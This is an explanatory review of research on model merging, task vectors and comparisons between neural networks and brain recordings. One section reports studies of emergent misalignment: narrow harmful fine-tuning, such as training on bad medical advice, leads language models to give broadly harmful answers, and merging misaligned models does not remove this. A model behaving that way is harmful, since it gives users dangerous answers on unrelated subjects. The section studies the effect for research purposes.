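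Lee and Ngo propose that a true average of networks should retain what the original networks learned, and so score higher on their training images than on new ones. Their merged models score 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points higher on the training images. But even the model in the last row passes this test, with only 23.5% on training images and 23.2% on new ones. The test can show that a merged model retained something from the original networks, but not that the merge was good.

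### Adding task vectors

Task arithmetic is a popular way to combine models fine-tuned on different tasks into one model that can do all of them. A task vector is a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before. Task arithmetic adds the task vectors, often scaled down, to the original weights. In *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025) explain why such a crude method can work.

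Let w₀ be the original weights, L₁ and L₂ the losses on two tasks, and η the step size. One step of gradient descent on the first task, using all of its data at once, changes the weights by −η∇L₁(w₀), where ∇L₁ is the gradient. This change is the first task vector, and the second is −η∇L₂(w₀). Adding both to the original weights gives:

w₀ − η[∇L₁(w₀) + ∇L₂(w₀)]

This is exactly one step of training on both tasks together, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Scaling the task vectors by a factor α gives a joint step of size αη.

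After the first step, the two procedures differ. One example is a model with a single weight w that starts at 0, a step size of 0.1, and task losses of (w − 1)²/2 and (w − 3)²/2. Training on the first task moves the weight towards 1, and training on the second moves it towards 3.

| | Task 1 alone | Task 2 alone | Sum of task vectors | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one step | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
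| After two steps | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Joint training takes its second step from 0.40, while training on task 1 alone takes it from 0.10 and training on task 2 alone from 0.30. Because each separate run lacks the other's progress, their gradients are too steep by 0.3 and 0.1. Multiplying the total, 0.4, by the step size of 0.1 gives the error of 0.04. Halving the step size to 0.05 cuts the error to a quarter, 0.01, because a second-order error shrinks with the square of the step size.

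The error can grow large over a long training run. In this example, the separate models eventually reach 1 and 3, so their task vectors add up to 4, while joint training settles at 2. Halving the sum corrects the error exactly in this case, which suggests why engineers scale task vectors in practice. Real networks have no such simple correction, but Zhou and colleagues derive an explicit bound on the error for feed-forward networks.

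They also ran experiments on seven vision benchmarks, summarised in the abstract on PMLR. The gradient from the first epoch, or pass through the data, dominated the rest of fine-tuning in size and direction. Merging models after a single epoch often worked about as well as merging fully trained ones. The exact result applies only if an epoch is a single step, whereas ordinary fine-tuning takes many small steps per epoch, so the practical evidence comes largely from these experiments. They suggest that engineers who plan to merge models could train them for much less time. *Model Merging* (2026) takes the idea further. In each layer, a few directions account for most of the task vector, so engineers can compress task vectors and reduce the interference between them.

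### Merging models that misbehave

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples can also cause broad, unintended harmful behaviour, an effect called emergent misalignment. For instance, a model that has learned to give bad medical advice may start to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

Arturi, Zhang and colleagues studied the weights of such models in their 2025 extended abstract, *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior*. They fine-tuned models on different narrow datasets and compared the resulting weight changes, or task vectors. The changes pointed in fairly similar directions, as measured by cosine similarity, and lay in overlapping subspaces, so many of the same combinations of weights had changed. Two random directions among a million weights would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.001, so chance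 is not a plausible explanation for the similarity.

They also interpolated between pairs of misaligned models, mixing each pair in varying proportions. The resulting models remained coherent and broadly misaligned. Averaging two misaligned models may therefore not cancel out the bad behaviour, even if the two learned it from different data.

Arturi and colleagues conclude that different narrow tasks lead to shared directions for harmful behaviour. The overlap in weight changes is better evidence for this than the interpolation, because harmless models fine-tuned from the same starting point can usually be averaged too, as with model soups. A smooth path between two models is therefore not specific to misalignment. The overlap could also come from something harmless that the datasets have in common, such as a question-and-answer format. A comparison with harmless fine-tuning in the same format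 would help test this. Because the fine-tuned models share an origin, the result provides little evidence about whether separately trained models would converge.

Later work is consistent with a shared mechanism but suggests that its reach varies. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) attributes the behaviour to directions that the model already had before the harmful fine-tuning. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on harmful answers in one of five synthetic domains, then tested it in the others. Misalignment spread further on tasks that the model had originally learned well, although this correlation is based on only six data points. This may be because a well-learned task relies on the same computations in every domain, so changing them in one changes them in all.

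## Comparing language and vision models with the brain

Researchers usually compare a network with a brain by testing how well the network's activity predicts recordings of the brain, because they can't stitch a network to a living brain or average the weights of the two.

### Functional MRI and encoding models

Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which occur a few seconds after the neurons in an area become more active. The scanner takes a reading every second or two for each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue containing many thousands of neurons.

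An encoding model is a regression that predicts these readings from a network's activity. Suppose a person reads 200 sentences in the scanner. The researcher gives the same sentences to a language model and records one layer's activity in a table X, with a row for each sentence and a column for each neuron. The list y holds one voxel's readings for those sentences. Ridge regression, the usual method, finds the weights w that minimise:

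‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A layer often has thousands of neurons, and when there are more neurons than sentences, a regression without the penalty could fit all 200 readings exactly, including their noise, and then predict poorly on new sentences. For continuous stories, researchers also give the regression delayed copies of the network's activity to account for the slow blood response.

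The researcher fits separate weights for each voxel, predicts the responses to stimuli not used in the fitting, and correlates the predictions with the recordings. Some researchers then divide the correlation by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation possible given the noise in the recordings. They call the result a brain score.

A high score on held-out stimuli is good evidence that the layer contains information related to the voxel's response, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The score doesn't show what that information is. If longer sentences raise the voxel's activity and the layer encodes sentence length, the regression can score well from length alone. A high score also doesn't mean that the layer and the brain region are alike overall, because the regression can give almost no weight to most of the layer.

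### Why middle layers predict well

A language model's middle layers often predict brain activity better than its final ones. Cheng and Antonello (2024) tried to explain why in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, which was named the best extended abstract of that year. They used fMRI recordings of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of English podcasts, which gave about 33,000 readings per voxel. The language models were three sizes of OPT, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia.

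For every layer, Cheng and Antonello compared how well it predicted brain activity with its intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways its activity varies. Points along a bent wire in three-dimensional space, for example, have an intrinsic dimension of 1. The dimension is estimated from distances between neighbouring points. In d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows in proportion to r to the power d, so finding twice as many neighbours means going 2^(1/d) times as far. A distance ratio of 2 therefore implies one dimension, 1.41 implies two, and 1.07 implies about ten. They measured this on 10,000 short passages of general text, so the result describes the layer's usual behaviour rather than its response to the podcasts.

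Layers with a higher intrinsic dimension predicted brain activity better. The correlation across layers, averaged over voxels, was between 0.85 and 0.96 in the four models. In OPT-1.3B, brain prediction peaked at layer 17 of 24. Cheng and Antonello also fitted a readout at each layer to predict the next word, and its error began to fall sharply at the same layer.

Cheng and Antonello conclude that a language model works in two phases. It first combines words into an increasingly rich description of the text, then narrows that description down to a guess at the next word. All the layers have the same architecture, training data and objective, which rules out many other explanations for the differences between them. The model's layers predict brain activity best where the first phase ends, so Cheng and Antonello argue that brains and models share abstraction, not next-word prediction.

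Any two curves that rise and then fall over 24 layers will correlate strongly, so a correlation across layers is weak evidence. Nine snapshots of Pythia during training provide better evidence. Intrinsic dimension and brain prediction grew together, with a correlation of 0.94. The layer with the highest dimension changed during training and settled at layer 13, which was also the best layer for predicting the brain, so the architecture alone does not determine the peak. But the middle layers developed because they help the model predict words, so word prediction may still be why the model learned brain-like features.

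The work later grew into a full ICML paper, *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026), which used six language models and three speech models. It also added recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain (electrocorticography, or ECoG), taken while nine people heard a 30-minute podcast. The table shows how accuracy in predicting brain activity correlates across layers with intrinsic dimension and with the error in predicting what comes next. If the match with the brain depended on predicting what comes next, the last column should be close to −1.

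| Models and recordings | Intrinsic dimension | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, fMRI | 0.88 | −0.63 |
| Language models, ECoG | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| Speech models, fMRI | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Speech models, ECoG | 0.29 | 0.10 |

Intrinsic dimension is clearly the better guide for language models, but the relationship is much weaker for speech models. In the smaller version of WavLM, the fMRI correlation was slightly negative. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to simple sound features that match the auditory cortex.

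In the fuller version, Cheng and colleagues also reinterpret high intrinsic dimension as a symptom of rich linguistic features, not as the cause of the match with fMRI. They base this on a test of random features that contained no learned knowledge of language. As they raised the features' intrinsic dimension step by step, the average correlation with fMRI levelled off at about 0.04, while the best layers of trained models scored above 0.1 with a lower dimension. When they fine-tuned the smaller WavLM to predict fMRI, both its intrinsic dimension and its semantic content increased. This is some of their best evidence, because they changed the model instead of only observing it, but it comes from a single speech model.

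### Four checks on the match with language

Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, used a much smaller dataset, in which six adults each read 243 simple sentences of about 13 words. Parra kept the most reliable 10% of voxels in language regions and tested 16 models trained on text. OPT-2.7B had the highest brain score, 0.65. This score is the raw correlation divided by a noise ceiling of 0.32, so the raw correlation would be about 0.21.

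Parra first checked whether the number of brain measurements could explain the scores, as each scan contained about 200,000 voxels. Compressing the recordings to 50 components, which kept 75–80% of the variance, made no reliable difference to the scores of intact models. But Parra compressed only the brain data, so the check did not test whether the number of model predictors could explain the scores. OPT-2.7B still supplied 2,560 predictors for about 194 training sentences.

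The second check applied two other similarity measures to OPT-2.7B. A bias-corrected form of CKA rose to between 0.61 and 0.87 in the final layers, depending on the person. Gromov–Wasserstein distance is based on the matching between two sets of points that best preserves the distances within each set. It fell with depth, so the later layers were more similar to the brain. Parra found that the brain scores largely predicted the CKA scores, so CKA adds little independent support.

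For the third check, Parra replaced the language models with three similar models trained on protein sequences. The protein models' brain scores were at most 0.03, compared with 0.23 for the weakest text model. This shows that the architecture and the regression alone cannot produce a high score. The result is much weaker evidence that the match is specific to human language, because protein models have a vocabulary of amino acids and may not even encode which words a sentence contains. A model trained on computer code, or on English with the words shuffled, would be a stricter comparison.

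Finally, Parra removed the positional encodings, which mark each word's position in the sentence. Brain scores fell by up to 0.4, with the largest drops in models that predict the next word. Models that fill in missing words can partly infer word order from the context on both sides. Parra takes the drop as evidence that sentence structure matters. But the models were trained with these encodings, so the scores may have fallen only because removing them broke the models. Retraining a model without word order would separate the two explanations.

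### Models that predict equally well

Many vision models now predict the visual cortex about equally well. McNeal, Deb and Murty (2024), in *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models*, distinguished between such models by making tiny changes to the images. This kind of test searches, within a strict size limit, for the change to each image that most alters the model's predicted brain response. People can't see the change, so the brain's real response should hardly change.

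Two models can agree on ordinary photographs and still differ on other images. Suppose one predicts a voxel's response as a, and the other as a + 100b, where b measures a fine texture and is always zero for ordinary photographs. The two predictions are identical for those photographs, but raising b by 0.01 raises the second prediction by 1.

All the encoding models that McNeal and colleagues tested were highly sensitive to such changes, but some much more than others. In a later conference abstract, *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models*, McNeal, Deb and Murty (2025) report correlations above 0.46 for every model. The normalised variance between models was 0.002 for accuracy and 0.025 for robustness. Part of the fragility comes from the regression, since they could make the models more robust without losing accuracy by using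 only a few of the network's features.

In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) tested whether an image change that disrupts one model also disrupts others. They studied brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and places, using recordings from four people. Changes designed for standard networks had little effect on other models, so networks with nearly equal scores were relying on different details of the image. Changes designed for networks with adversarial training, which makes a network resist such disruption, had more effect on other models.

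A ranking by prediction alone would miss these differences and could favour the wrong model, because in the 2024 paper adversarial training made brain prediction worse. Superposition can also lower a brain score, which is another reason to treat small gaps between scores with caution. But a measure isn't better just because it separates models more widely. McNeal and Ratan Murty plausibly assume that the brain ignores these tiny changes, but they did not record brain responses to the altered images.

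### What 25 studies say together

In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies published between 2023 and 2025, 22 of which use encoding models. They chose fMRI because it is the most common method and has good spatial resolution. They don't give search terms or say how many studies they rejected, so it is hard to tell how representative the 25 are.

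They use the studies to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If models converge on a representation of reality, and brains represent the same reality, then whatever drives models together should also bring them closer to the brain. López-Cardona and colleagues consider three such factors:

- **Size and ability.** Antonello and colleagues found that brain prediction rises with the logarithm of model size. Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, and the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed.
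- **Range of tasks.** Aw and colleagues found that training models to follow many kinds of instruction improved brain alignment by 6% on average. Gao and colleagues found no significant benefit when they compared models of equal size.
- **Kinds of data.** Models trained on both images and text usually did better than models trained on one of them. Small and colleagues, in a paper from the 2024 UniReps volume, found this advantage in language and social regions but not in visual ones.

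López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence generally supports convergence, though not uniformly. That seems too generous for model size, where Lin and colleagues' control addresses the most obvious alternative explanation. The third factor has the most consistent support, but many of these models learned from matched images and text, so some of the shared structure came from training. Even a perfect trend would be indirect evidence of convergence, because larger models could predict brain activity better just by handling language better.

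The evidence for the middle-layer advantage is stronger, since it appears in many kinds of text model, but the exact depth varies. OPT models peak about three-quarters of the way through and LLaMA models peak earlier. The encoder of the speech model Whisper improves all the way to its last layer, and some models that combine vision and language also do best in late layers. Even where the best layer is not the final one, that is a weak prediction to confirm, because if the best of 24 layers were random, it would be correct 23 times out of 24.

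Parra's results also go against the pattern. All the models that fill in missing words, and most of those that predict the next word, peaked in their final layers. Parra's best model belongs to the same OPT family that Cheng and Antonello used, so the difference may come from the method. Parra averaged these models' activity over each isolated sentence, while Cheng and Antonello followed long stories word by word.

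The 25 studies overlap, which makes their agreement less persuasive because one flaw could affect several of them. Five use the same collection of recordings as Parra, about half include a version of GPT-2, and one is Cheng and Antonello's own abstract. López-Cardona and colleagues rated each study's support by judgement, without pooling effect sizes, and they advise readers to treat the effects of size and depth as qualitative patterns. The review therefore supports a common but not universal advantage for middle layers, and offers only suggestive evidence of convergence.

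### Matching representations and matching computation

A more basic objection is that two systems can have similar representations and still compute different things. Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind spoke about this in the workshop's online series in May 2025, and the abstract is on UniReps' *Community* page. In controlled experiments, Lampinen and colleagues found that simple linear features dominate complex ones in a network's representation, and common features dominate rare ones, even when both matter equally to its output.

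This can mislead an encoding model. Suppose a voxel's response is 3a + c, where a and c are unrelated features with equal variance, and later brain regions need both. A network that represents a but not c can still predict the voxel with a correlation of 0.95, even though it lacks one of the two features those regions need.

Prince and colleagues (2024) make a related argument in *Representation with a capital 'R'*. They reserve the capital letter for activity that the rest of the system uses, as opposed to activity that merely encodes information. In their view, encoding models and representational similarity analysis mostly test whether activity encodes information. They propose that researchers specify how later stages read out the information, then disturb the activity to see whether behaviour changes as expected. The paper appeared at UniReps 2024, presumably as an extended abstract,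 since it is not in PMLR's volume for that year.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2024) go further in *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*, an opinion piece from the same workshop. They describe a case in which the most predictive models were inconsistent with known properties of the neural circuit. They argue that by selecting models for their regression scores, neuroscientists have mostly rediscovered which features suit linear regression.

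Researchers who use encoding models have a partial answer. Cheng and colleagues' random features had a high dimension but scored poorly, so complex features don't always score well in regression. Comparing layers within one model also keeps the training data and objective constant, which makes the comparison more informative than a ranking of unrelated models. Cheng and Antonello accept that similarity alone is a poor basis for conclusions about the brain's mechanisms, and their claim is about which stage of a language model most resembles the brain.

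McNeal and Ratan Murty argue that encoding models are useful because researchers can use them to design experiments. They used adversarially trained networks to change images in ways that raised the predicted response of a brain region. Images changed for a face region came to look more face-like, and in images changed for a place region, people turned into parts of the background. Researchers could show these images to people in a scanner and check whether the response changes as predicted. Because the images are designed to expose the model's mistakes, a match would be much stronger evidence for the model than another high correlation on ordinary photographs. It would still not show how the rest of the brain uses the response, which is what Prince and colleagues want to know.
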